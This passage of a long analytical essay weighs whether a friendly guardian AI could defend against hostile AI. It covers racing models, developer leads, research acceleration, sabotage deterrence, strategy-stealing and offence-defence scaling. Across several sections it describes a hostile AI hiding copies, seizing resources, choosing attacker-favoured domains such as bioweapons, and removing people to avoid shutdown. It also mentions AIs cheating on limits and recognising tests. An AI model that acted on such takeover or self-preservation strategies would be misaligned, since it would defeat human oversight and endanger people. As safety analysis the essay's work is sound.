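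Alexander's main argument for a hard takeoff came from evolution. It took about twenty million years to get from cows to hominids with spears, but only tens of thousands more to get from there to nuclear weapons. He suspected that the last steps mostly required larger brains, whose size was limited by things like the width of the birth canal. Those limits don't apply to computers, so once researchers had a few basic principles, they might reach superhuman ability just by building a bigger machine. AI did improve as developers built bigger machines, but this took years and enormous amounts of hardware, and produced many models of intermediate ability. A jump within days therefore looks less likely than it did in 2015, though AI's growing part in its own development could still make the remaining steps much faster.

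### A mathematical model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the race mathematically. Unlike Dr. Amoral, who loses control because he ignores the danger, the teams in this model all understand it and still skimp on safety.

Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI succeeds with probability *s*, the winning team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. When μ is large, the race is decided by skill, while when μ is small, a team can gain a lot by skimping on precautions.

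A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own choice.

The simplest case is when nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. If a team reduces its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning rather than letting a rival win is worth *s* × *e*, so the expected gain is ε*se*/μ. The team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case it has added ε to the chance of disaster, so the expected loss is ε/*n*. The two are equal when

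*s* = μ/(*en*),

or when *s* = 1 if μ is at least *en*. The chance of disaster is therefore 1 − μ/(*en*) when μ is smaller than *en*, and zero otherwise.

The formulas for all three kinds of information give the following chances of disaster when μ = 2 and *e* = 1.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
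| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

Five teams are more dangerous than two in every row, because each team is less likely to win and so has less to lose by taking risks. However, five teams can be safer than two when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. With μ = 4 and *e* = 0.5, the chance of disaster is about 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five. Only low-capability teams take risks in this situation, and one of them is less likely to win when there are more teams.

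Knowledge of capabilities usually increases the danger as well. The model is always safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Whether it is more dangerous for teams to know every team's capability or only their own depends on the other values, and knowing every team's can be safer when μ and *e* are both low.

When all capabilities are known, the leading team in the model chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1, where Δ is its lead in capability over the second-best team. With *e* = 1 and a lead of 0.3, it chooses a safety level of 0.3 and has a 70% chance of causing a disaster. If it were any safer, the second team would cut its own precautions to overtake it. With *e* = 0.5 and the same lead, the leader can raise its safety level to 0.6, because the second team would rather let a fairly careful rival win than win carelessly itself. Friendlier relations,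 represented by a lower *e*, therefore increase safety in the model, as a longer lead does.

Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust, agreeing on common aims and merging teams, which resembles the network of laboratories Bengio has proposed. Their model leaves out much that matters for a defending AI. The race ends when the first AI is built, so the model has no period in which the winner could use its lead to protect people from later AIs. The model also assumes that every team sees the same trade-off between speed and safety, but a real laboratory may convince itself that its AI is safer than it is, which would make the outcome worse than the model's equilibrium.

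### Leads in 2026

A builder that finishes first still needs time to make the defender safe and deploy the defences, so its lead must be longer than the two tasks take together. With a six-month lead, four months of safety work and three months of deployment would make the defence a month late.

The builder can save time by doing some of the work in advance, because only safety work that has to wait for the finished AI uses up its lead. In computer security, developers have also given defenders early access to a new model so that they can repair their systems before attackers get anything similar. Starting to deploy the AI before the safety work is finished would save more time, but it would risk giving an unsafe AI a great deal of access.

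Alexander estimated in Astral Codex Ten that the best closed models are about six months ahead of the best open-weight models. He thought this gap had held for several years and would probably continue. If the closed models were aligned and the open ones dangerous, the closed models would have six months to warn people, help them prepare and plan a strategy.

Measurements put open-weight models three to seven months behind closed ones. *Open-weight models*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, lists several estimates for different abilities. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested skill in computer attacks and found that the Chinese model GLM-5.2, released with open weights in June 2026, matched a closed model from February on narrow tasks, but only one from November 2025 on longer attacks against simulated networks. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026)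 compared the same model with closed ones on a general index of ability.

| Estimate | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | about 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| yaroslavvb, June 2026 | General | 3.4 months |
| AISI, 2026 | Computer attacks | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Reasoning about furniture assembly | about 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Computer attacks | 6 to 7 months |

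None of these leads is longer than the seven months in the example. It is unclear whether the lag is growing or shrinking. Epoch AI found a slightly longer lag in general ability in 2026 than in 2025, but AISI's estimate for computer attacks has fallen from the 6 to 10 months it gave for earlier open models. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports AISI's warning that defenders therefore have less time to prepare for new kinds of attack.

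A defender only a few months ahead of an attacker could still be much stronger. GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the index that yaroslavvb used, the level GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier, but Claude Fable 5, the best closed model at the time, was already at 60. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model at computer attacks when it was released, but "significantly less capable than the strongest closed U.S. models".

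The lead over open models matters against criminals and hobbyists, but it matters less if the careless builder is another large laboratory. The leads between large laboratories are much shorter. In the data that Epoch AI published with its May 2026 estimate, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, released on 19 February, scored 156.6 on the group's index of general ability. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro followed two weeks later with 157.7, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 156.2 in April. These differences are well within the margins of error. A laboratory may have a stronger unreleased model, but so may its rivals. On this evidence, no developer could count on even a one-month lead in which to finish its safety work.

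### What faster progress does to a lead

In the autumn of 2026 METR spent 11 weeks studying how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the earlier period as March 2024 to October 2025. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR was confident that growth in computing power for training did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

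The figure of two is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from other laboratories. Lorica also points out that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because it could have helped other developers. The redaction protects Anthropic's lead in a way that OpenAI's 2015 plan would not have, but it also prevents outsiders from checking the size of that lead.

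If AI progress has doubled in pace, as estimated, researchers are working far more than twice as fast. Cotra (2026) explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. An AI's overall ability depends on training compute and algorithms, so if compute grows no faster than before, algorithms must improve about two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If both matter equally, progress is proportional to the square root of each, so the work must speed up by the square of two to three, or roughly four to nine times. New ideas also get harder to find, which raises Cotra's guess to about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally reported a speed-up of about twelve times.

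Cotra works at METR but had no part in the study and did not see the redacted evidence. She warns that the acceleration could compound as better AI speeds up work on its successor, and that a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The takeoff would then last months, which is slower than the jump Alexander described but fast enough for a lead of a few months to matter a great deal.

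Whether acceleration makes a six-month lead more or less useful depends on why the follower is behind. If AI doubles the speed of research, the builder in the earlier example might need two months for safety work instead of four. If deployment still takes three months, because hospitals and power companies have to install the defences, the total falls from seven months to five.

- If followers stay six months behind because they learn by copying each new release, the builder now finishes with a month to spare. Its AI is also further ahead in ability, since six months contain a year's worth of progress at the old pace.
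- If followers are behind by a fixed amount of research and speed up just as much, they close the gap in three months. The builder, who was a month late before, is now two months late.
- If only the leader speeds up, the lead grows. With the leader moving at twice the follower's pace, a six-month lead becomes a twelve-month lead after half a year.

The open-weights figures offer some support for the first two cases. Open models stayed about three to four months behind in general ability while Anthropic's pace, by METR's estimate, doubled, which fits the first case. AISI found that open models are catching up in computer attacks, which fits the second case better. The third case might arise if a laboratory kept its best model for its own researchers, which could be very valuable, judging by Cotra's figures.

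But safety work may not get twice as fast. The agents that Chen and colleagues tested could reduce faults that a benchmark measures, but AI is less help in judging whether a model behaves well only because it recognises a test. With faster progress, each new model also has more new abilities to check. If the safety work still took four months, the builder in the first case would again be a month late. Faster progress therefore makes a lead more useful for overpowering a rival than for being careful.

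### Careful developers at the frontier

Many people who worry about AI have concluded that a careful developer should enter the race to build it. Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, compared the situation to a race through a minefield in *Racing through a minefield* (2022). A developer that moves too fast may step on a mine, but if it moves too slowly, a less careful one gets ahead and may set off a mine that kills everybody. His suggestions for a careful developer included working on alignment, warning others about dangers, keeping important information secure, and using its AI to defend against other people's AI. He also wanted developers to avoid racing where they could.

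Carlsmith's *AI for AI safety* (2025) gives another reason for having access to the best models. Carlsmith hopes for a "sweet spot" in which AIs are capable enough to greatly improve safety research, risk assessment and society's ability to hold back dangerous development, but cannot yet overpower people. Carlsmith argues that developers should use AI for that work and try to stay in the sweet spot for as long as possible. A developer with a lead could delay its next model while its current one worked on safety, but a developer without a lead would fall behind if it did the same.

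Anthropic is the clearest example of a company founded on this kind of reasoning, though its chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes its purpose differently. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says the company's "Race to the Top" aims to show that responsible practices are possible and get competitors to copy them, not to build safe AI before others can build unsafe AI. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and reports that those companies almost always take more interest in the practice after a few people do this. Anthropic also publishes safety methods for others to use.

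The main objection is that the same reasoning speeds up the race. Every laboratory can believe it is more careful than the others, and each new entrant gives the others a reason to hurry. Alexander saw this in 2015, when he wrote on Slate Star Codex that OpenAI looked like "an act of desperation", with a Dr. Good taking a big risk to get ahead of the various Dr. Amorals. Amodei acknowledges that although the Race to the Top works best for the leading company, being ahead also speeds up the field.

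The racing model gives a rough idea of how much good a new entrant must do. When nobody knows any team's capability, the chance of disaster depends on the number of teams multiplied by their enmity, *e*. With μ = 2 and *e* = 1, a fifth team raises the risk from 50% to 60%. To bring it back to 50%, the new team would have to reduce everyone's enmity from 1 to 0.8. The model doesn't allow one team to be more careful than the others or to teach them better methods, so it is somewhat unfair to Anthropic. But it shows that good intentions are not enough to justify joining, since every team in the model would prefer a safe AI to a disaster.

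By September 2026 Amodei himself wanted to slow AI development. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Amodei feared that a swarm of such agents could take over the internet within six to twelve months. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Altman joined the call.

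Amodei's plan has three steps. Laboratories would first give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, which Anthropic promised to do on its own. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult. Finally, democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. In his November essay, Amodei also proposed legislation, including a speed limit to prevent AI from completely taking over its own improvement.

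Amodei thinks calls for a pause made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about dangerous AI from the weak models of the time. Researchers can learn far more from today's models, and he believes an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. Such a slowdown would not lengthen anyone's lead, but it would let researchers do more of the safety work before the dangerous AI exists, so a careful developer could manage with a shorter lead.

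Amodei's critics doubt that a leading company should decide the pace. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that the race is dangerous but points out that Anthropic is winning it and was preparing to sell shares to the public. He questions whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself at all. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, with little argument, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their jobs.

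The evidence is mixed. Without developers at the frontier who cared about safety, there would be fewer published methods and probably less outside access to the models. However, METR's study suggests that one of those developers has also doubled its own speed. Amodei, who has an interest in the answer, gives examples of influence on competitors, but they concern hiring more than the pace of research. The case for joining the race is strongest if other companies would have reached the same point nearly as soon, which nobody can observe directly.

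### Whether rivals would allow a leader

Even a developer with a long enough lead might not get to use it. Turchin and colleagues warned that a state might strike first if it saw that a rival was building a guardian AI. This possibility is the basis of the strategy proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI.

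Hendrycks and colleagues reason that a state has good reason to sabotage a rival's superintelligence project before it succeeds. If the rival keeps control of the superintelligence, the rival becomes overwhelmingly powerful, and if it loses control, everyone is in danger. The state could start with spying and secret cyberattacks that spoil the training of a model, and go as far as bombing data centres. They call this stand-off "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy, and think that it already describes the position of the great powers. To keep it stable, they suggest that states build data centres away from cities and make clear in advance how they would escalate.

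If they are right, a large lead in building a guardian AI gives others a reason to attack. The AI's friendliness doesn't help much, because a foreign government can't easily check it and may not trust the builder's word. That government may also object to a truly friendly AI that carries out another country's idea of what is good for people. But the threat of sabotage might slow careless projects as well as careful ones, and so provide some of the time that Amodei wants.

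Deterrence of this kind requires each state to know how close the others are to superintelligence. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that this is much harder than Hendrycks and colleagues allow. METR's experience supports this. Even with Anthropic's cooperation, internal data and interviews with about 15 employees, METR could not tell whether progress had become a tenth faster or nearly three times as fast. Most of the acceleration did not come from extra computing power for training, so a state using satellites to count data centres would have missed it.

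Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025), also doubt that states could rely on sabotage to stop a determined rival. The rival could protect its data centres, spread them out or keep copies of its models elsewhere. The nuclear comparison is weak here because a nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack that everyone can see, while under MAIM a state has to attack first, on uncertain evidence, to prevent something that may be years away. That state might start a war over a harmless project or wait too long to stop a dangerous one.

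In one encouraging precedent, as Slate Star Codex notes, the United States was for a time the only country with nuclear weapons and mostly failed to press its advantage before the Soviet Union stole the plans. The Soviet Union put up with the American lead while it worked to catch up, which it could expect to do. But a guardian that stops every rival AI would make a lead permanent, so a rival would have more reason to act early.

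Agreements could reduce the incentive to attack. Amodei welcomes an incident-reporting hotline the White House has set up with China, and wants more cooperation on safety. But he also wants to keep export controls on China and insists that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, which Beijing could reasonably take as a plan to stay ahead of it. To reassure Beijing, whoever is ahead would have to let Chinese inspectors see what the AI can do. In the racing model, that kind of knowledge usually makes the race more dangerous.

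## Whether the stronger AI wins

A defending AI could be trustworthy and ready in time and still lose. Premise 5 requires it to be strong enough to win, and premise 2 is that only AI could defend against hostile AI. Strength in such a conflict depends on secrecy, surprise and the choice of where to fight, as well as on computing power. Some kinds of harm are also much easier to cause than to prevent.

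### A specialist against a generalist

In a half-joking Facebook post from 2016, which Muehlhauser reproduced, Yann LeCun gave two reasons to expect that a specialist AI defender would beat a hostile AGI. People were already good at building machines with superhuman skill in a narrow field, such as a $30 toy that could beat its owner at chess, but nobody knew how to build an AGI. The specialist could also put all its power into destroying the AGI, which would have to spend some of its resources on taking over the world.

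Suppose each side has 100 units of computing power and the hostile AI uses 40 of them for its takeover. It then has 60 units to protect itself against the specialist's 100. To win, the specialist must cancel all 60. If finding a hidden copy of the hostile AI takes twice as much effort as hiding it, 100 units of searching cancel only 50 units of hiding, and the hostile AI survives.

LeCun's plan assumes that the specialist can find its target. A chess program can see all its opponent's pieces, but a hostile AI may have copied itself to computers around the world, and the specialist has to destroy every copy that could restart. If there are 50 copies and the specialist has an independent 95% chance of finding each one, its chance of finding them all is about 8% (0.95⁵⁰).

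The plan also depends on which AI is built first. LeCun imagines people building the specialist after the malevolent AGI exists, which gives the AGI time to prepare. It could postpone its takeover and devote everything to survival. Or it could acquire more computing power. If it doubles its 100 units before the specialist is ready and still uses 40% on the takeover, it has 120 left for protection. People could avoid this delay by building the specialist in advance, but they would then have to design it without knowing what it would be fighting.

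Destroying an AGI is a broader task than playing chess, because the AGI could respond by hiring people, buying companies or persuading a government to protect it. A specialist AI that understood only computer networks would miss these moves, and one that understood them all would be close to an AGI itself, with the same problems of trust.

LeCun later made the same claim seriously. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces an online exchange from 2019 in which he listed several protections against a badly designed superintelligent machine. One was a second machine built solely to neutralise it. He said the second machine "will win every time" if it has similar computing resources, because specialised machines always beat general ones. That rule holds for chess but not for every task, since general language models have overtaken many earlier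 specialised programs, for example in translation.

In remarks reported by the 311 Institute, LeCun compared the specialist to a tiger, a shark or a virus, any of which can kill a more intelligent human. The comparison shows that intelligence does not guarantee survival. But over a long time, people have used general intelligence to drive tigers out of most of their range and to eradicate smallpox. A tiger wins when it meets an unprepared person at close quarters, so the outcome again depends on who moves first.

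LeCun has also relied on other defences. An interviewer in Axios' *Facebook's Yann LeCun* asked about a hedge-fund program that maximises its returns by buying food and destroying the rest of the world's supply. According to The Mary Sue's *Facebook Head of AI Trusts Society as a Failsafe Against Evil*, he answered that society has "a lot of checks and balances" to prevent such evil. His answer could be true even if the specialist AI would lose, because it depends on whether laws and institutions can stop the program.

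Stuart Russell described a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee and which disables a human who might switch it off. Tony Zador, a neuroscientist who took LeCun's side in the 2019 debate, replied that people might build "protector robots", at least as well armed, whose only aim was to stop other robots from killing people. The coffee robot would then run a considerable risk by attacking anyone. The protectors wouldn't have to win every fight, as long as they made attacking a worse plan than leaving people alone. However, they could deter only an AI that expects to be caught and has something to lose.

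Russell found the idea "terrifying". Bengio took him to mean that the protectors would have weapons and could have badly specified goals as well. LeCun answered that the protectors would be like police rather than soldiers, with jurisdiction only over AIs. But the protectors would have to respect that limit, and the cheating rates of 2026 suggest that AIs don't reliably respect stated limits.

LeCun also suggested that if some AIs became too clever for people to set their goals, equally powerful AIs could do it. He compared this to a generative adversarial network, in which one program produces fakes, such as images, while another learns to detect them. Bengio replied that such detectors tend to be biased. If the detector stops learning, the program that makes the fakes ends up producing only one kind that gets past it. Leaving a defending AI unchanged after thorough testing would be cautious,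 but it could give the AI the same weakness.

### Copying the hostile AI's strategy

A friendly side might not need a better strategy than its enemy if it could use the same one. *The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano, 2019) sets out the assumption that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size has an analogous strategy that would gain them a similar amount of flexible influence. Flexible influence means things like money and computing power, which people can use for whatever they later decide they want. If friendly AIs and their owners begin with 99% of the world's resources, they should therefore expect to keep about 99% of the influence. They could do better by cooperating to shut down the hostile AIs.

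The name "strategy-stealing" comes from a proof in game theory. In some games, such as noughts and crosses, an extra move never hurts. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could make any opening move and then follow that strategy too. Both players would win, which is impossible, so the second player cannot have a winning strategy.

Christiano's assumption fills a gap in an argument by the researcher Jessica Taylor. In her *Strategies for coalitions in unit-sum games*, players compete for shares of a fixed prize. The shares always add up to one, and the rules treat every player alike. She proves that a coalition with at least (*k* − 1)/*k* of the players, where *k* is a whole number greater than 1, can secure at least (*k* − 1)/*k* of the prize on average, whatever the unknown facts about the environment turn out to be.

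In the proof, the friendly players copy the hostile ones. Suppose 10 of 100 players are hostile. The 90 friendly players divide into nine groups of ten, and each group independently follows the hostile group's policy. The rules treat every group the same, so each of the ten has the same expected share, a tenth. The hostile players therefore can't expect more than 10%. The friendly groups don't have to coordinate with one another any better than the hostile players do, which is useful because a large alliance is easier to spy on than a small one.

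The guarantee is weaker for smaller majorities. A coalition with 60% of the players is guaranteed only half the prize, and a reader of Taylor's post showed that some coalitions with almost two thirds of the players can't get more than that.

Taylor also points out that the theorem is difficult to apply because the friendly side has to know the enemy's policy, and in the real world the best way to gain resources depends on where one starts. A hostile AI that runs a chip factory has options that a friendly AI in a hospital cannot copy directly. *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* notes that copying also fails if one side can hide its strategy or the other cannot carry it out. The prize in the theorem is also fixed, and no player can destroy part of it or kill the other players, so the theorem applies to a competition for resources but not to a war of extermination.

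Christiano examines eleven ways the assumption might fail. The most basic concerns alignment. If people can get excellent work only from AIs that don't share their aims, the hostile side has better thinking that its opponents can't copy. People are also fragile. A hostile AI could threaten to kill them, and they might have no equivalent threat against an AI that can restore itself from a backup. People may care less about the distant future than the AI does and spend their resources on the present. In the comments on the post, Christiano added that some people might hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed a good idea at the time.

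Wei Dai, a writer on AI safety, raised a more general objection in the same discussion. People want an AI that respects their decisions, including their mistakes, but a hostile AI doesn't have to respect those decisions and can exploit the mistakes. If its strategy is too subtle for people to understand, they may not let their own AI copy it. Christiano replied that people's instructions need not be as narrow as "start a car company". They could tell their AI to acquire whatever resources it judged useful and to keep those resources under their control. This deals with bad business decisions, but it is less clear how people could check that they were still in control of an AI whose plans they didn't understand.

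The assumption matters because small differences in growth rate compound. Suppose a hostile AI starts with a tenth of all resources and doubles them 1.2 times for every doubling on the friendly side. After *n* friendly-side doublings, the ratio of hostile to friendly resources rises from 1/9 to 2^(0.2*n*)/9. The two sides are equal when 2^(0.2*n*) = 9, which gives *n* = log₂(9)/0.2, or about 16.

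| Doublings on the friendly side | Hostile AI's share of all resources |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 5 | 18% |
| 10 | 31% |
| 16 | just over 50% |
| 20 | 64% |

If both sides grew equally fast, the hostile AI's share would stay at 10%. The friendly side would fall behind at this rate if it gave up a sixth of its possible growth rate, for example by obeying laws that its enemy ignored or accepting an alignment tax on each new model. A one-time loss does less damage. If people immediately used up half of the friendly side's resources and both sides then grew at the same rate, the hostile share would rise from 10% to 18% and stay there.

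The example also shows that the friendly side's advantage shrinks if it waits. At first it has nine times as many resources as the hostile AI, but after ten doublings it has only 2.25 times as many. If it means to use its superiority to shut the hostile AI down, it should do so early, which requires it to know early that the AI is hostile. Dai concluded instead that if copying is too hard, or wouldn't get people most of what they want, they might do better to seek a lead large enough to prevent hostile AIs from arising, or to get governments to cooperate in preventing them. Seeking such a lead is the guardian version of the proposal.

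### How the balance changes with scale

Equal resources don't mean equal chances of winning, because the offence-defence balance may favour one side. For example, if an attacker needs $3 million to overcome $1 million of defences, the balance favours the defender three to one.

According to *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), "offense-defense balance" can also refer to how likely countries are to attack, how much damage attacks do, or how difficult they are. These measures can conflict, since an attack may be expensive and rarely succeed but do enormous damage when it does.

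Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, argue that the balance between attack and defence often depends on how much both sides invest. If an attacker needs $3 million to overcome $1 million of defence, $6 million won't necessarily overcome $2 million. An attacker can go round a wall along half a border, but a wall along the whole border may be very hard to overcome. Doubling both sides' budgets can therefore help the defender a great deal. France's Maginot Line didn't extend along the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and Germany took advantage of the gap when it invaded in 1940.

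Garfinkel and Dafoe work this out mathematically for flaws in software. Suppose a system has *N* flaws. The attacker finds *A* of them at random and the defender independently finds and repairs *D*, with neither number larger than *N*. The defender misses any given flaw with probability (*N* − *D*)/*N*, so the expected number that only the attacker knows about is

*A* × (*N* − *D*)/*N*.

If there are 100 flaws and both sides find the same number, the results are as follows.

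| Flaws each side finds | Flaws that only the attacker knows about |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9 |
| 30 | 21 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 70 | 21 |
| 90 | 9 |
| 100 | 0 |

At first, more effort on both sides helps the attacker, because the two are mostly finding different flaws. Later it helps the defender, who by then has found most of the flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this offensive-then-defensive scaling. Better AI for both sides has much the same effect as more effort, so it could make things worse for some time and then much better. The model leaves out the new flaws that programmers keep adding. If they add flaws faster than the defender can find them, the defender never reaches the stage where more effort helps it. But the model also assumes that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated. If both use similar AI tools, they are likely to find the same flaws, which helps the defender.

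The same pattern appears in their model of a land invasion. The defender has to spread its troops along the whole front, while the attacker can concentrate on a few points. When both armies are small, the attacker breaks through easily, but only so many troops can usefully fight in one place. In the version with ten points of attack, where breaking through takes a two-to-one advantage, equal armies reach a stalemate once they are large enough for the defender to hold every point at half the maximum strength.

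Four conditions are together enough to produce this pattern:

- A defender who fully covers a point can hold it.
- With enough investment, the defender can cover every point.
- With less investment, there are gaps for the attacker to exploit.
- The attack as a whole succeeds if it succeeds at even one point, and fails if it fails at all of them.

Missile defence probably doesn't meet the second condition. Suppose each defending missile has a 90% chance of hitting its target and the defender fires one at each attacking missile. On average, one missile gets through in an attack of ten, and ten get through in an attack of a hundred, even though the defender has also fired ten times as many. More investment on both sides therefore lets more missiles through, unless the defender can fill the sky with missiles that don't collide with one another. Garfinkel and Dafoe think large swarms of defending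 drones might manage this, because drones can hover and coordinate, but they consider it far from certain.

The second condition matters most for premise 5. A friendly AI with plenty of resources has good prospects if an attacker has a limited number of ways in and the AI can close them all. If the attacker can keep inventing new ways in, or if every defence has some chance of failing, even a defender with far more resources will suffer some losses. Whether it can withstand them depends on how much harm a single successful attack does.

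Speed matters as well as quantity. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) models an attacker who must get through several layers of defence before being detected. A small change in the two sides' relative speed affects the chance of a breach as much as an enormous change in the number of attacks, though the defender can compensate by adding layers in proportion. In a simplified example, six layers each independently stop 90% of attacks, so one in a million gets through. If faster attackers reduce that 90% to 80%, 64 times as many attacks get through, but three more layers bring the rate back below one in a million.

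It is hard to predict whether AI will speed up attackers or defenders more. Defenders can deliberately slow an attack, for example by requiring human approval for risky actions or limiting how fast data can leave a network. Attackers also often have to move slowly to avoid setting off alarms. A defending AI might therefore not need to be faster than its enemy if the systems it protects delay that enemy.

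### The attacker's choice of domain

This section has so far assumed that the two sides fight in the same place, but an attacker can usually choose where to fight. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Bengio objects to the idea that good AIs would defeat bad ones because good people are more numerous. He writes that rogue AIs could pick a method that strongly favours the attacker, and that a lethal first strike might leave no time for countermeasures.

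A hostile AI can have a large advantage in an attack even when the friendly side has far more resources. If the friendly side has 90% of all resources and divides them equally among ten domains in which an attack could be fatal, it has 9% in each. The hostile AI can put its entire 10% into one of them. This is less of a problem for computing power, which a defender can switch from one job to another within minutes, but factories, hospitals and trained staff take much longer to redirect.

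The friendly side also won't use all its resources for defence. LeCun's specialist had an advantage because the hostile AI had to divide its effort, but here it is the friendly side that has other work, such as growing food and curing diseases. If it uses a tenth of its 90 units for defence, it has 9 units to defend all ten domains.

Bengio's main example is biological attack. Someone can prepare such an attack secretly and carry it out all at once, and the harm then grows exponentially while the defender looks for a cure. Being more intelligent than the attacker may not be enough. According to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), even a very capable AI for predicting proteins may not easily find cures for toxic agents that a somewhat weaker one has developed. The balance between attack and defence matters most in fields where AI is approaching the best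 performance possible, because a defender can no longer count on having the better model and a head start of several months would help very little.

According to Bengio, people have seldom used biological weapons in war mainly because attackers can't be sure that the weapon will spare their own side. Even if they had a cure, the pathogen could mutate and make it useless. An AI trying to eliminate humanity wouldn't have this reason to hold back. Friendly AIs, however numerous or strong, can't directly replace this long-standing restraint.

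A rogue AI that depends on people to run power stations and make chips could still have a practical reason not to use a weapon that would kill them, because without them it would eventually shut down too. Bengio expects this restraint to disappear once AIs control robots that can do the physical work, since an AI bent on self-preservation would then have an incentive to get rid of people before they could switch it off. Malicious people who direct an AI to build such a weapon would still be vulnerable to it, but that gives them no reason for restraint if they don't care whether they survive.

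One reply is that defenders usually have more resources and, above all, can prepare. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, makes a version of this argument in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). *AI 2027* is a detailed scenario of AI development with an ending in which a misaligned AI kills everyone. Buterin finds this ending inconsistent because it also has cures for cancer and ageing available by 2029, and people with such powerful medicine should be less helpless against disease than they are today. He concedes that many of his countermeasures would be unrealistic to deploy quickly in the present world, but the scenario is set in a more technologically advanced one, and if one side gets superhuman technology, the other should get it too.

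Preparation can reduce how much an attacker gains from surprise. Cleaner indoor air, for example, works against many airborne diseases without anyone having to identify the pathogen first. If each infected person would normally infect three others, and measures already in place block 70% of those infections, each person infects only 0.9 others on average and the outbreak shrinks. The defender needs only enough protection to bring that number below one, not a perfect barrier or a quick cure. But measures against one kind of attack may do nothing against another, and an attacker who can see them will look for a method they don't cover.

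Buterin's reply also depends on who makes the superhuman medicine. In *AI 2027* the best AIs are hostile and work together, so they could fail to invent an essential defence or deliberately produce a poor one. Good defences would require at least some of the leading AIs to be friendly and independent of the others, which is harder if their developers all use similar methods and data. The 80,000 Hours interview with Buterin mentions another way for the defenders to lose their advantage. Somebody might make a sudden leap, such as discovering an algorithm that increases effective computing power a hundredfold, then use it to find all the other improvements first and take over everything. The friendly side's resources just before the discovery would then hardly matter.

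### Defences that need no guardian

Measures such as cleaning the air protect people with or without a friendly AI, so they challenge premise 2, the claim that only AI can defend against hostile AI. If society hardens its hospitals, computers and food supply well enough, a hostile AI may be unable to do catastrophic harm, and nobody has to trust a defending AI with dangerous powers.

Buterin has made this into a general programme called defensive acceleration, or d/acc. He first set it out in *My techno-optimism*, a response to a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen (Fortune, 2023). Buterin (2025) explains in *d/acc* that the aim is to build technologies that shift the offence-defence balance towards defence without giving more power to central authorities. He believes the two parts belong together, because easy defence lets small groups look after themselves and helps free societies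 do well. If defence is hard, he expects a war of all against all, and eventually rule by the strongest.

This has clear advantages over relying on a defending AI. Engineers can test an air filter or a vaccine before they need it, but they can only predict how a superhuman AI would behave in battle. A filter also can't turn on its owners and raises few questions about who should command it. AI could still do much of the work, by designing vaccines or checking software, as long as people examined the results before relying on them. Premise 2 would then be partly true, but in a form that requires much less trust.

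Buterin's case rests partly on how often later technology has solved problems that earlier technology caused, such as smog and the hole in the ozone layer. But people had years to notice and respond to those problems. Their success is little evidence of how they would fare against an attack that might kill everyone before they could improve their defences, so those defences have to be hardened before any attack.

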